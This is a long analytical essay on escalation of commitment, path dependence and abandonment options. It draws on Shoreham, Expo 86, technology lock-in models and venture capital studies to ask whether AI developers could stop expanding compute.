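The federal regulator required an emergency evacuation plan before it would fully license the plant. Suffolk County, where Shoreham stands, had withdrawn from LILCO's planning in 1983, and public opposition grew after the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986. That July the state legislature created a public body, the Long Island Power Authority, with the power to buy LILCO and close the plant. In the spring of 1988 the authority made three offers for LILCO, rising from $8.75 to $12 a share, and LILCO's board rejected them all.

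Governor Mario Cuomo then negotiated a settlement. LILCO agreed never to operate Shoreham and to hand it over for dismantling. In return, the state would restore the company's finances through a series of price rises, beginning with one of 5.4% and two of 5%. In April 1989, while the agreement was awaiting approval, the federal regulator granted LILCO a full operating licence for the plant. LILCO's shareholders still approved the settlement in June.

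Shareholders bore the $1.4bn that the regulator had disallowed, although part of it was tax-deductible. They also went without dividends for five years, which LILCO estimated cost them about $1bn. Customers became responsible for the other $4.2bn, spread over 40 years, and for $965m of decommissioning, closure and property costs. In 1994 Shoreham accounted for 32% of the average customer's bill.

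The settlement made stopping affordable for LILCO by moving three-quarters of the construction cost to people who had taken no part in its decisions, but it did not recover the wasted money. Ross and Staw used the case to develop a theory of how organisations finally abandon a failing course of action. Shoreham suggests that, at that stage, new evidence may matter less than an agreement about who will pay.

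LILCO found it much easier to drop two other reactors it had planned for Jamesport, further east on Long Island. It abandoned them in 1980, before construction began, but kept building Shoreham. The company faced the same regulators and much the same public fears in both places, so it probably continued at Shoreham because of the money and work already committed there. Continuing could still have been economically sound, since much of the plant was already built.

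### Expo 86

Expo 86, the world's fair in Vancouver, followed a similar path, except that it opened. In 1978 the government of British Columbia expected the fair to lose $6m. By 1985 the projected loss was more than $300m, and the government still went ahead.

William Bennett, the province's premier, had promoted the fair in public. According to Radzicki and colleagues' summary of Ross and Staw's account, he tied the fair so closely to his career that he might have lost office by withdrawing. In the last stage, pressure from interest groups, the cost of stopping and wider hopes for the region's economy dominated the decision. Public promises therefore gave Bennett a personal stake in the fair and encouraged other people to make plans that cancellation would upset.

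Radzicki and colleagues came to a different view after interviewing Bennett, who told them that the fair was meant to attract international attention, tourism and trade, and to leave the city with better infrastructure. Critics who looked only at the operating loss therefore left out most of the expected benefits. If the government expected benefits worth $400m, for example, the fair was worth holding whether it lost $6m or $300m.

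That defence could be right, but it is hard to test. Politicians have an incentive to describe a costly project's goals broadly afterwards, and benefits such as international attention have no agreed price. But the rising loss alone does not prove escalation.

### How much two cases can prove

Ross and Staw picked projects that had already escalated. Such cases can show how escalation happens but not how often, because they leave out projects that were stopped after equally bad news. Lists of famous failures have the same weakness. Sleesman names Shoreham alongside Boston's Big Dig, a highway project, but a fair count would also have to include cancelled plans such as Jamesport.

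Broader surveys count cost overruns instead. The National Regulatory Research Institute found that more than two-thirds of the nuclear plants it reviewed cost over twice their first estimates. One of them, Davis-Besse in Ohio, cost nearly five times its estimate but went on to generate power. Shoreham's ratio was about the same in 1977. A large overrun is therefore poor evidence that a company should have stopped.

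Some projects may go over budget because their promoters lied about the cost. Winch describes a study by Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues of 258 transport projects, which ran over budget by 28% on average. Honest errors should have produced underspends about as often as overspends, so the researchers concluded that promoters had deliberately understated costs. Winch argues that the funders are the ones who escalate in these cases. The promoters are not escalating, because they expected the overrun. The funders release money in stages, so the promoters have to keep deceiving them while the evidence against the project builds up. This gives the funders several chances to stop, but they may not want to admit an earlier mistake.

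The investigation of LILCO is unusually good evidence because it included more than 11,600 pages of testimony and had to judge managers by what they could have known at the time. Yesawich lists many errors that the investigation found, including the decision to halt work in 1971, but failing to abandon the plant is not among them. However, the regulator was deciding which costs customers should pay, so it had less reason to ask whether LILCO should have abandoned the plant.

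The four forces at Shoreham also followed the order the model suggests only loosely. The system for recovering costs from customers, a structural force, was there from the start. The economics of finishing, a project force, were probably strongest near the end, when little work remained. The case supports the claim that exit became harder as LILCO spent more, but gives weaker support to the idea that one kind of force replaced another.

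### Is an AI data centre like a nuclear plant?

Large AI compute projects share some of the features that made Shoreham hard to stop. The first stage of Anthropic's deal with Microsoft would use up to a gigawatt of electricity, somewhat more than Shoreham was designed to produce. Both kinds of project need large investments before anyone knows whether demand will justify them. Pausing either can also be expensive. LILCO lost its priority with suppliers when it paused, and an AI developer that stops ordering chips could lose its place in the queue to a rival.

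Competition may put more pressure on an AI developer than LILCO faced. LILCO had a monopoly, so its customers could not switch to another electricity company while it reconsidered. An AI developer that slows down alone may lose customers and staff. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that apparent sunk-cost errors in organisations probably result from pressures of this kind more often than from psychological causes.

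Data centres are much easier to divide into parts than nuclear reactors. A single reactor produces nothing to sell until it is complete and licensed, and one uncooperative county was enough to make Shoreham almost worthless. A data centre developer can open one hall at a time and earn money from the first while building the next. If its contracts allow, it can also cancel the last few halls and keep the rest, which makes it less likely to face a choice between finishing everything and losing everything.

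Because revenue starts earlier, a developer also soon finds out whether customers want the first hall's capacity. LILCO, by contrast, spent two decades on Shoreham without any experience of selling power from the plant. But strong early sales can encourage a developer to order too much capacity for later stages.

Chips have a far shorter useful life than a power plant. LILCO's customers were to pay for Shoreham over 40 years, while AI chips lose most of their value within several years as faster ones arrive. The owner has another chance to stop each time the chips need replacing, so one bad purchase cannot bind a developer for decades. But computing contracts may last longer than the chips. Some of Anthropic's commitments run to 2045, long enough for several generations of hardware.

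Rapid ageing also makes it more expensive to leave machines idle. If $10bn of chips become obsolete and lose their value evenly over five years, they lose about $167m a month whether or not anyone uses them. The owner of unused chips bears this loss on top of the interest and maintenance that the owner of an unused reactor would pay. A developer that could stop buying chips might therefore still find it hard to switch off the ones it has.

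Shoreham had almost no resale value. By April 1995 its new owner had sold only about $873,000 of equipment from a $5.6bn plant, although more sales were to follow. A proposal to convert it to burn natural gas was never carried out, partly because LILCO thought a new plant would be cheaper. By contrast, another company can use an AI data centre for the same purpose as the first tenant, so the owner can often relet it. Reletting is easiest when only one developer wants to leave. If demand for AI fell, or all developers had to slow down together, many of them would offer spare capacity at the same time and rents would drop.

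The largest difference may be who pays for failure. AI developers have no captive customers and no commission that sets prices to cover their costs, so the losses would fall mainly on their shareholders, lenders and suppliers. That should make them more careful than LILCO was, as long as the people approving the orders expect to share in the losses. The public could still bear some costs. For example, if a utility builds power lines for a data centre that never opens, the utility's other customers may have to pay for them.

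Having many separate suppliers and lenders could also make stopping harder. New York could offer LILCO a way out because it controlled the price of electricity on Long Island and could pass the loss on to a million households. A developer that wanted to leave its contracts would have to negotiate with each supplier and lender separately, and none of them could spread the loss that widely.

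## How can a series of small choices close off alternatives?

Work on the Shoreham plant continued through years of bad news, but path dependence can limit a company's later options even when nothing has gone wrong and every purchase was sensible. Economists worked out much of its logic in the 1980s by studying how one technology wins out over another.

### A queue of buyers

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagined two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out, and each must choose A or B and keep it. They are rational and know exactly what each technology offers them at that moment. But a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, for example because its makers learn from its use.

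Suppose A-fans get a value of 10 from technology A and 8 from technology B, and B-fans get the reverse. Each adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value for everyone who comes later. The table shows which technology a newly arrived B-fan would choose.

| Earlier adopters of A | Earlier adopters of B | Value of A to a B-fan | Value of B to a B-fan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | B |
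| 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 | Either |
| 3 | 0 | 11 | 10 | A |
| 6 | 3 | 14 | 13 | A |
| 10 | 0 | 18 | 10 | A |

If a and b are the numbers of people who have adopted A and B, a B-fan chooses A when 8 + a is greater than 10 + b, which means when a − b is greater than 2. Once A leads by more than two adopters, its lead outweighs B-fans' preference for B, so every later buyer chooses A and the lead can only grow. Likewise, if B leads by more than two, every later buyer chooses B.

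*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes one technology's lead over another as a random walk between two points of no return, so chance decides which one wins. Suppose each buyer is equally likely to have a natural preference for either technology, and a buyer who finds the two equally attractive tosses a coin. Both technologies then start with a 50% chance of winning. After one buyer, the leader's chance is 71%, and with a lead of two it is 93%. On average, one technology is locked in after about six buyers, even though there may be thousands in the queue.

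Reversing the result soon becomes expensive. Before the first sale, any subsidy above 2 would persuade an A-fan to buy B. Once ten people have adopted A and nobody has adopted B, the subsidy has to exceed 8 to persuade even a B-fan, and the required amount rises by 1 with each further sale of A.

Arthur also described conditions in which lock-in doesn't happen. If the benefit of earlier adoption stops growing before it outweighs people's own preferences, both technologies can survive. In the example, a bonus that never exceeded 1 would leave every B-fan buying B. Some technologies become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive once the best dam sites are taken, so it tends to share the market with other sources.

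Lock-in can be harmless. In this example, A and B are equally good, so buyers as a group lose nothing by settling on A. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), makes the stronger claim that an economy can lock itself into an inefficient technology. In one of its examples, the first buyer gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B is the better technology if more than thirty people adopt it. Buyers who consider only today's value all choose A, so B never reaches that number.

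### Keyboards, institutions and companies

The economic historian Paul David gave the theory its most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, in 1985. Arthur also uses it in his paper. Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in the 1870s to stop an early typewriter's typing bars from jamming. Employers then bought QWERTY machines, typists learned to use them, and other manufacturers copied the layout. The layout stayed in use long after the jamming problem had gone.

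David attributed the QWERTY keyboard's lock-in to three conditions. Typists' skills had to match their machines, hiring became cheaper for each employer as more typists learned the same layout, and retraining was costly. A company that buys AI chips may face similar conditions, with engineers in place of typists.

The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that path dependence should be even more common in politics than in markets. Institutions are expensive to set up, people organise their lives around them, and early winners can use their power to change the rules in their favour. In a market, a rival firm can take customers from a bad one, but politics has no close equivalent. Founders also deliberately make some institutions hard to change.

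Companies fall between markets and governments, since they face competition but also run on rules and authority. In 2009, Jörg Sydow, Georg Schreyögg and Jochen Koch described three phases through which an organisation becomes path dependent. In the preformation phase, it has many options, though its history already influences which ones it considers. The formation phase begins at a critical juncture, when a decision starts a self-reinforcing process. One pattern of action becomes dominant and the alternatives get steadily less attractive, but managers can still choose them. In the lock-in phase, the organisation keeps repeating the pattern even when better options appear.

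This version of lock-in is looser than Arthur's. A company in the last phase still has a narrow range of choices, so it may be able to change how it does something but not stop doing it. To escape, it needs at least one alternative that it could actually adopt.

Sydow and colleagues named four mechanisms that can drive the process. People save effort by following the same rules (coordination), assets are worth more together (complementarity), practice makes a familiar activity more efficient (learning), and people back what they expect others to back (adaptive expectations). An outsider can look for these mechanisms as well as a history of repeated choices, since a company that buys the same chip ten times may be locked in, or the chip may have been the best one each time.

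### How often is lock-in a mistake?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices have lasting effects but doubt that markets often get stuck with a bad result that someone could have avoided. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice lasts but does no harm. A developer might pick one of two equally good chips, write its software for that chip, and stay with it. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly but nobody could have known, for example, if the other chip improves faster than any engineer expected. Third-degree path dependence, the only kind that is a market failure, involves a mistake that people could have avoided or could now correct at a cost lower than the benefit.

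By this standard, a company that keeps old equipment is often doing the right thing. If an old chip costs $1 an hour to run, and a new one doing the same work costs $1.50 including its purchase price, the company should keep the old chip. The new chip may be the better technology, but the company has already paid for the old one. Liebowitz and Margolis class this as first-degree path dependence.

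Their main theoretical objection is that Arthur's model leaves out people who could profit from fixing the problem. If B will eventually be worth more than A, the owner of B can subsidise the first buyers and recover the money from later ones. Buyers can also choose the technology they expect to win. Third-degree lock-in therefore requires someone who knows, or could find out, that B is better but fails to profit from that knowledge.

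Sony's early lead in video recorders did not lock the market into its Betamax format. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977, the American company RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format that could record for four hours, compared with Betamax's two. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, and by 1983 Betamax had 12% of the world market. VHS overcame Sony's lead because it had a strong owner and a longer recording time, which customers cared about.

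Liebowitz and Margolis also reject the keyboard example. David had repeated a claim that typists who retrained on the rival Dvorak layout would recover the cost within ten days of starting. In an earlier article (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis disputed the evidence that QWERTY was worse at all. They conclude that nobody has convincingly documented a case of a market sustaining an avoidable error.

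David later replied that path dependence describes how a process unfolds, whether or not the outcome is inefficient. That is a fair answer about the definition, but it makes the original keyboard story less striking. Pierson's argument is a stronger reply for cases outside ordinary markets, where ownership and competition correct fewer mistakes. The test itself is also a problem, because Liebowitz and Margolis count staying as efficient whenever switching would cost more than it would gain, so a very high cost of leaving can never by itself be a failure.

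Whether lock-in is inefficient matters less for AI pacing than for economics. Slowing down could be ruinously expensive for a developer even if each of its purchases was reasonable at the time. In the terms above, this would be first- or second-degree path dependence, which Liebowitz and Margolis consider common.

The proposed remedy, in which an investor subsidises a change and recovers the money later, may not work for pacing AI development either. The owner of VHS could profit from a better video format by selling it. But if slower AI development made the world safer, most of the benefit would go to people who pay the developer nothing, so no investor could recover the subsidy.

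Two disputed examples are too few to show that harmful lock-in is rare. But a claim that it has happened needs more evidence than an account of increasing returns. The same caution applies to AI compute, where several of the mechanisms are plausible but few have been measured.

### What reinforces itself in AI compute?

Large-scale training is the clearest candidate for a learning effect, because engineers who have kept tens of thousands of chips working together should make fewer mistakes the next time. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), in spring 2026 only five companies had been able to spend billions on building a leading model, and three of them were getting little for it. This spending alone evidently did not give them the skill. But the essay attributes Meta's poor results to dysfunction and changes of leadership, so the successful companies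 may have been better managed rather than more practised. The essay's judgement also came before Meta released its Muse Wonder model in October 2026.

Another reason skill may favour large training runs is that some improvements in method save little compute in a small run but a lot in a large one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in one of 10²⁵. A developer that keeps finding such techniques builds up knowledge that is worth most if the developer keeps training at large scale.

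Smaller developers could also benefit from some of this progress, such as better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of each year's public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, while better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. However, the largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so techniques that help only at large scale would have shown little benefit.

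Fitting software to particular chips creates a complementarity effect, because the chips and the software are worth more together than apart. Nvidia and Anthropic have agreed to adapt their products to each other, which shows that both expect to gain from a close fit. There is no public information on how much a developer would lose by switching chips.

Waiting for another supplier can also take years. Nvidia has announced a larger system for 2027, but *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform* predicts that most of the machines will not be in place until 2029. Under this forecast, a company without large numbers of Google's chips could not serve models as big as Google's and Anthropic's to all its users until then. This is one forum writer's estimate, but it illustrates how an early choice of supplier could limit the size of the models a developer offers, even if the developer remains free to buy elsewhere.

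Suppliers have a reason to break this kind of lock-in, as Liebowitz and Margolis would predict. Nvidia and Google own their chip designs, so either can offer a discount, an investment or engineering help to win a customer from the other. Nvidia's pledge to invest in Anthropic could work this way. Anthropic's software already runs on four families of chips, which suggests the company has not reached the lock-in phase with any of them. But a subsidy for changing suppliers also makes it easier to keep buying chips.

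A developer that has secured land, a substation and cooling at one site can often add a building there more cheaply than it can start elsewhere, which may tie it to that location. This is weaker evidence that the developer must keep growing, because power connections have the same limit as the hydroelectric dams in Arthur's example. Developers take the cheapest ones first, and later ones are likely to cost more or take longer.

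A site can also go to someone other than the developer that first wanted it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute had access to less than half of the world's total. Google and Meta together owned about a third, but used much of it for other things, including Google's cloud business and recommending content to users. Many others could therefore take over a building that a developer gave up, unless they were cutting back too.

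The feedback loop between compute and revenue is the mechanism most likely to affect total spending. More compute lets a developer build better models and serve more customers, whose payments help buy more chips. Suppose each dollar spent on compute brings in $1.30 within a year, after other costs, and the developer spends it all on more compute. Its compute budget then grows by 30% a year. If each dollar brings in only 90 cents, the budget shrinks by 10% a year unless investors add money.

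Anthropic raised $81.3bn when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). At least some of the growth in compute therefore depends on what investors expect, as well as on what customers have paid. Arthur suggested that when buyers care about the future number of adopters, a belief about which technology will win can become self-fulfilling. Similarly, investors who expect a developer to grow give it money to expand, which makes it look like a better investment. This process can also reverse if investors lose confidence.

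Diminishing returns weaken the link between compute and better models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a developer that gave up a large share of its compute would lose less ground than the size of the cut suggests. If a step takes ten times the compute, halving the compute sets a developer back about 0.3 of a step. Customers might still leave for a rival with a slightly better model, and a developer with half the chips could not serve as many customers. Evidence on how revenue responds to a cut in compute would do much to settle how damaging a cut would be, but no frontier developer has deliberately tested this.

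### What exactly would be locked in?

A developer might be committed to ever larger training runs, to one supplier's chips, or only to spending a lot on compute. Somebody who wants to slow AI down would have to break a different commitment in each case. The best recent evidence on training runs comes from Anthropic.

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published data on how its models had improved. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers limit themselves partly by pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns from large amounts of text, and the loss measures how well it predicts that text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores.

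Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that algorithmic progress generally means needing less training compute to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or better data. Kaplan wrote that this kind of progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities, according to a Chinese account of his post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that were ahead of every earlier model.

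A model's capability can rise without better pretraining. Three older Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The improvement came from later stages of development, which include reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so the scores don't show that the improvement took little of it.

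The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays Anthropic's clarification that the 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Nesov notes that the word "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. This matters because a limit on training would be meant to catch the largest models.

An outside review agrees with Kaplan's data. The non-profit evaluator METR studied Anthropic's internal records for about 11 weeks and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason for the acceleration. METR's researchers guessed that much of it came from using AI in the research itself. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence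 that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

Yet Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers use it to test ideas, generate artificial training data and do reinforcement learning. A single training run may take only a small part of a developer's compute budget. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 69 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140m. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9bn, more than 60 times as much.

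Larger training runs therefore seem to be where Anthropic is least likely to be locked in. Kaplan thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10²⁶ operations. UA.News reports that the company has also postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, while smaller research continues. A delay of a few weeks is only weak evidence, but a company tied to a fixed schedule of ever larger runs would have found even that difficult.

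Dependence on one supplier's chips is more plausible for developers that have adapted their software to a single make, and it could last for years. For a developer like Anthropic, which has kept several suppliers, dependence adds to the cost of switching but probably doesn't rule it out. In either case, it would not force a company to buy more chips than it needs.

A high level of spending is the strongest candidate for lock-in, because compute freed from one use can almost always go to another. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a training run, the developer can run more experiments on the freed chips. Each experiment may also become more valuable, since it tests a more capable model. Efficiency could then raise demand for compute rather than reduce it, and researchers would come to plan their work around the larger supply.

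How a developer divides its compute would partly show which alternatives it still has. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives this division as one of three measures it offers the public, and the company expects its figures to change if developers agree to slow down. A developer could slow the improvement of its models by shifting compute from research to serving customers, without changing its total bill. It would still be free to choose how to use its machines, though perhaps not how many to pay for.

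## Does investing in stages preserve the freedom to stop?

Developers that buy compute in stages hope to learn whether more is worth buying before they pay for it. Quinn recommended moving in steps partly for this reason. But new information helps a company only if the company can still act on it, and after bad news the best action may be to stop. In finance, the right to stop a project at a known cost is called an abandonment option. A small example shows what this option is worth and how a company can lose it while still paying in stages.

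### What the right to stop is worth

Suppose a developer plans a data centre in two stages. Stage one costs $2 billion, earns nothing by itself, and reveals whether the site's prospects are good or bad, which are equally likely. Stage two costs $10 billion and brings in $16 billion if prospects are good, or $4 billion if they are bad.

A developer that commits to both stages at once spends 12 and gets back 10 on average, so the plan is worth −2. If it can wait for the news and then stop for free, it gains 6 from stage two after good news and nothing after bad news. That averages 3, so the plan is worth +1 after paying 2 for stage one. The right to stop is therefore worth 3, which is a 50% chance of avoiding a loss of 6.

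If stopping carries an exit charge, k, the developer pays it half the time, so the plan is worth 1 − 0.5k, which is zero when k is 2. Once k reaches 6, stopping costs at least as much as going on, so the second decision no longer matters and the plan is worth −2 again, even though the developer still pays in two instalments.

Managers can also lose the value of the option to stop by not using it. If they continue in a share q of the bad cases, the plan is worth 1 − 3q. It therefore loses money if they continue in more than a third of those cases, even though stopping is free.

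Finally, suppose the developer has to order half of stage two before the news arrives, so it has already committed 7 by then. After good news it spends another 5 to earn 16, and after bad news it stops, so the plan is worth −2 − 5 + 0.5 × 11, or −1.5.

| Plan | Average value ($bn) |
|---|---|
| Commit to both stages at once | −2 |
| Wait for the news, with free exit | +1 |
| Wait, with an exit charge of 2 | 0 |
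| Wait, with an exit charge of 6 or more | −2 |
| Free exit, but managers carry on in half the bad cases | −0.5 |
| Free exit, but half of stage two ordered before the news | −1.5 |

Ordering 5 early lowers the plan's value by the same amount as an exit charge of 5, because the developer loses the money only if it stops. Early orders also make stopping less attractive after bad news. With half of stage two already paid for, finishing would lose only another 1 instead of 6, so a slightly hopeful forecast could lead the developer to continue. The plan loses less if the developer can use the site in parts. If the half it ordered early could earn 2 by itself after bad news, the plan would be worth −0.5.

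### Can a company tell when to stop?

The example assumes that stage one gives a clear answer. In *What Is Not a Real Option*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) argued that many business projects never produce one. A real option is an investment in a business asset, such as a factory or a technology, that gives a company the right but not the obligation to invest further. Managers had begun to call all sorts of staged projects real options, but Adner and Levinthal argued that flexibility comes from being able to abandon a project, and that splitting a large payment into smaller ones doesn't create it.

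Someone who holds an option on a company's shares has three aids to stopping that project managers usually lack: they can't improve the company, they see the share price every day, and they must decide by a fixed date. Project managers can keep working on a project to make it more valuable, and it has no quoted price and usually no expiry date. *Toward a behavioral theory of real options* quotes an earlier observation by Bowman and Moskowitz that without a visible price, it is hard to know what to do when a decision is due.

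Adner and Levinthal's central argument is that a company can never show that a project won't work, although it can show that one does. A team that misses a technical target has learned only that it could not reach the target with that much time and money. It could still try another method or offer the product to different customers. Each new attempt may be reasonable, and the people who approved the first stage may not have thought of it. A company that can always redefine the goal or run one more test therefore never reaches the stopping point in the example.

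Unreliable evidence lowers a plan's value even when managers are disciplined and can stop at no cost. Suppose the evidence from stage one is correct with probability a, whether it is favorable or unfavorable, and the developer always follows it. The plan is then worth 6a − 5, so it makes 0.4 if the evidence is correct 90% of the time and loses money if the evidence is correct less than about 83% of the time.

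People in the company also have different stakes in stopping a project. Dropping one matters little to an executive with twenty, but it may end the career of the manager running it. Managers at one technology company told Adner and Levinthal about a "death row" of projects that the company had formally agreed to end but repeatedly allowed to continue.

Their remedy is to fix a project's market, milestones and deadline at the start, and to end the project if it misses them. A company that does this will sometimes discard a useful discovery because it was looking for something else. They also doubted that a whole company could bind itself this way, since ignoring the rule may look sensible when the time comes to stop. Head office can impose a deadline on a project team, but if a company's entire business is frontier AI, only its board and investors are in a position to impose one.

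Adner and Levinthal add that a pattern of growing investments is not evidence that a company is managing them as options. A company that does this should abandon more projects, and abandon them earlier, than one that doesn't. For AI developers, the relevant evidence would be orders they cut or declined to place after bad news.

### The replies

Three replies appeared in the same issue of the journal. In *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow objected that abandonment is only one kind of flexibility. A company can also change a project's size, delay it, or design it to have other uses later. They thought rigid stopping rules were a mistake because managers set them before learning anything from the project. If a company fails to stop a hopeless project, they argued, its management is at fault, not real options theory.

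Their example is a team that wanted to sell services using Bluetooth, a short-range wireless technology. The original plan required a large, irreversible investment and assumed that millions of suitable devices would be in use within three years. McGrath met the team in 2001, and it redesigned the project around small markets where customers would pay for the technology as it then existed. The company later closed the separate venture and moved the work into an existing business, a change that was easier because it had spent less.

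Zardkoohi (2004), in *Do real options lead to escalation of commitment?*, argued that escalation is likely mainly in organizations that are regulated or not run for profit. The Shoreham nuclear plant fits this claim, since its owner was a regulated monopoly. Kogut and Kulatilaka (2004), in *Real options pricing and organizations*, expected companies to develop rules of thumb that counter their managers' biases, because companies that handle staged investments badly tend to suffer for it.

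In their rejoinder, *Real options and real tradeoffs*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) objected that the replies treated a real conflict as an implementation problem. Better management can't remove the conflict, because the freedom that lets a team discover new possibilities also gives it reasons never to stop.

McGrath and colleagues are right that a company can benefit from flexibility without abandoning anything. Tiwana, Keil and Fichman (2006) similarly suggested that managers who keep a troubled software project going may be responding rationally to options inside it. But the broader definition doesn't help much with the question of stopping. AI compute is easy to redirect, which makes it a safer purchase but also means a developer can nearly always find a reason to keep it.

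Later evidence from inside companies favours Adner and Levinthal. Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, studied the mobile phone maker Sony Ericsson, which reviewed its projects in stages to limit its early commitments. Early on, too much was uncertain for anyone to disprove a project's business case. Later the facts were easier to get, but people were focused on finishing and less inclined to update the case. When they did revise a case downwards, the extra attention this drew from the organisation seemed to make cancellation less likely. Klingebiel and Esser found the same pattern in data from a second company.

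### Do professional investors stop?

Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies over several rounds of funding, so they have repeated chances to stop. They also have good reason to stop weak investments, because they profit from choosing well and can put their money elsewhere. *Throwing good money after bad?* (Guler, 2007) examined their investments in the United States between 1989 and 2004 and also studied qualitatively how they made decisions. The more rounds a venture capital firm had taken part in, the less likely it was to end an investment, although the evidence suggested that expected returns fell from round to round.

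Venture capitalists rarely announce that they have given up on a company, so Guler had to infer it. *On the Return to Venture Capital* (Jovanovic and Szentes, 2007) describes a rule that counts an investment as terminated after 462 days without recorded funding. Guler had applied the same rule to an earlier version of the data, which followed 1,745 companies founded between 1989 and 1993. The rule could misclassify a company that no longer needed the money.

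Jovanovic and Szentes kept 1,355 of those companies for their analysis. Each year, they counted how many of the remaining companies succeeded, by going public or being acquired, and how many lost their funding. The yearly success rate fell from 15% at age four to 4% at age eight. Investors did not give up more often as success became rarer. The yearly termination rate was 9% at ages one and two, 6% at age four and 4% at age eight.

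Yet this pattern may not be a mistake. Jovanovic and Szentes fitted the data quite well with a model in which every termination is efficient. In the model, venture capitalists drop the weakest companies early because they could spend the time on new ones. The remaining companies are better on average, so fewer of them should lose their funding. Guler's finding that expected returns fall is harder to reconcile with this account, though a late round can return less than an early one and still be worth funding.

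Guler attributes the reluctance to stop partly to politics within firms and partly to pressure from co-investors and from the people whose money the firms manage. Guler's earlier *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance* found that individual biases explained only part of the pattern. Firms were equally good at managing their successes but differed in how well they ended their failures, and those that ended failures at the right time did better in the long run. Firms with more investment experience, and with less money and staff to spare, seemed better at ending failures. *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options* (Guler, 2007) suggests that firms differed in this because signs of failure are more ambiguous than signs of progress.

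These results count against Zardkoohi's view that the profit motive largely prevents escalation. McGrath, a critic of Adner and Levinthal, had recommended ruthlessly closing projects that miss their goals. In *Venture Capitalists may not be so good at stopping failing projects* (2007), McGrath called the research "sobering" for people who had given that advice, and expected ordinary companies to be worse than professional investors at closing such projects.

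### Ordering compute before the news

AI developers have another problem, because they order before the evidence arrives. At Anthropic's usual lead time of 12 to 18 months, a developer that wants more chips in early 2028 may have to order them in late 2026, before it has trained the models that will run on them or seen what customers will pay. This is like the example where half of stage two had to be ordered early, but the share may be much larger.

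Growth widens the gap. If a developer's compute triples every year and it orders everything 12 to 18 months ahead, its existing purchase commitments are enough to raise its capacity to between three and five times the current level. If it learns that its current capacity isn't paying for itself and immediately stops ordering, its capacity will still grow for another year or more, unless its contracts let it cancel.

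Staging still protects the developer from some losses, because a developer that orders one year's capacity at a time can skip the next order, which it couldn't do under a five-year contract. Electricity companies face a similar choice when they decide which power plants to build for data centres. They learn only gradually which data centres will materialise, as developers secure grid connections, build, and find tenants. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) warns that planning models with only two stages can undervalue flexibility in such conditions. In theory, then, many small decisions are worth more than the single one in the example. But Adner and Levinthal's warning applies here too, since news that arrives in small pieces may never make stopping clearly right at any one point.

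A developer could also wait for the news and pay extra for fast delivery. If this premium adds m to the cost of stage two, the plan is worth 1 − 0.5m, because the developer pays the premium only after good news. A 20% premium on stage two's cost of 10 would reduce the plan's value to zero, but at any premium below 60%, waiting would still be better than ordering everything before the news. Anthropic paid a premium of this kind for its short-term compute. But a developer can rely on late purchases only if someone has spare machines, and during a shortage it may lose customers while it looks for them.

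### Amodei's bet

Dario Amodei described the problem in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of about $10bn. If that growth continued, it would reach $100bn at the end of 2026 and $1tn at the end of 2027. Building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two, so the company already had to decide how much compute it would want by then.

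Suppose Anthropic had ordered $1tn a year of compute, starting at the end of 2027. Amodei said that if revenue came to only $800bn, "no hedge on earth" could prevent bankruptcy. The company would also go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, reaching $250bn by the end of 2027, or if the tenfold growth arrived a year late, leaving revenue at $100bn when the $1tn bills began.

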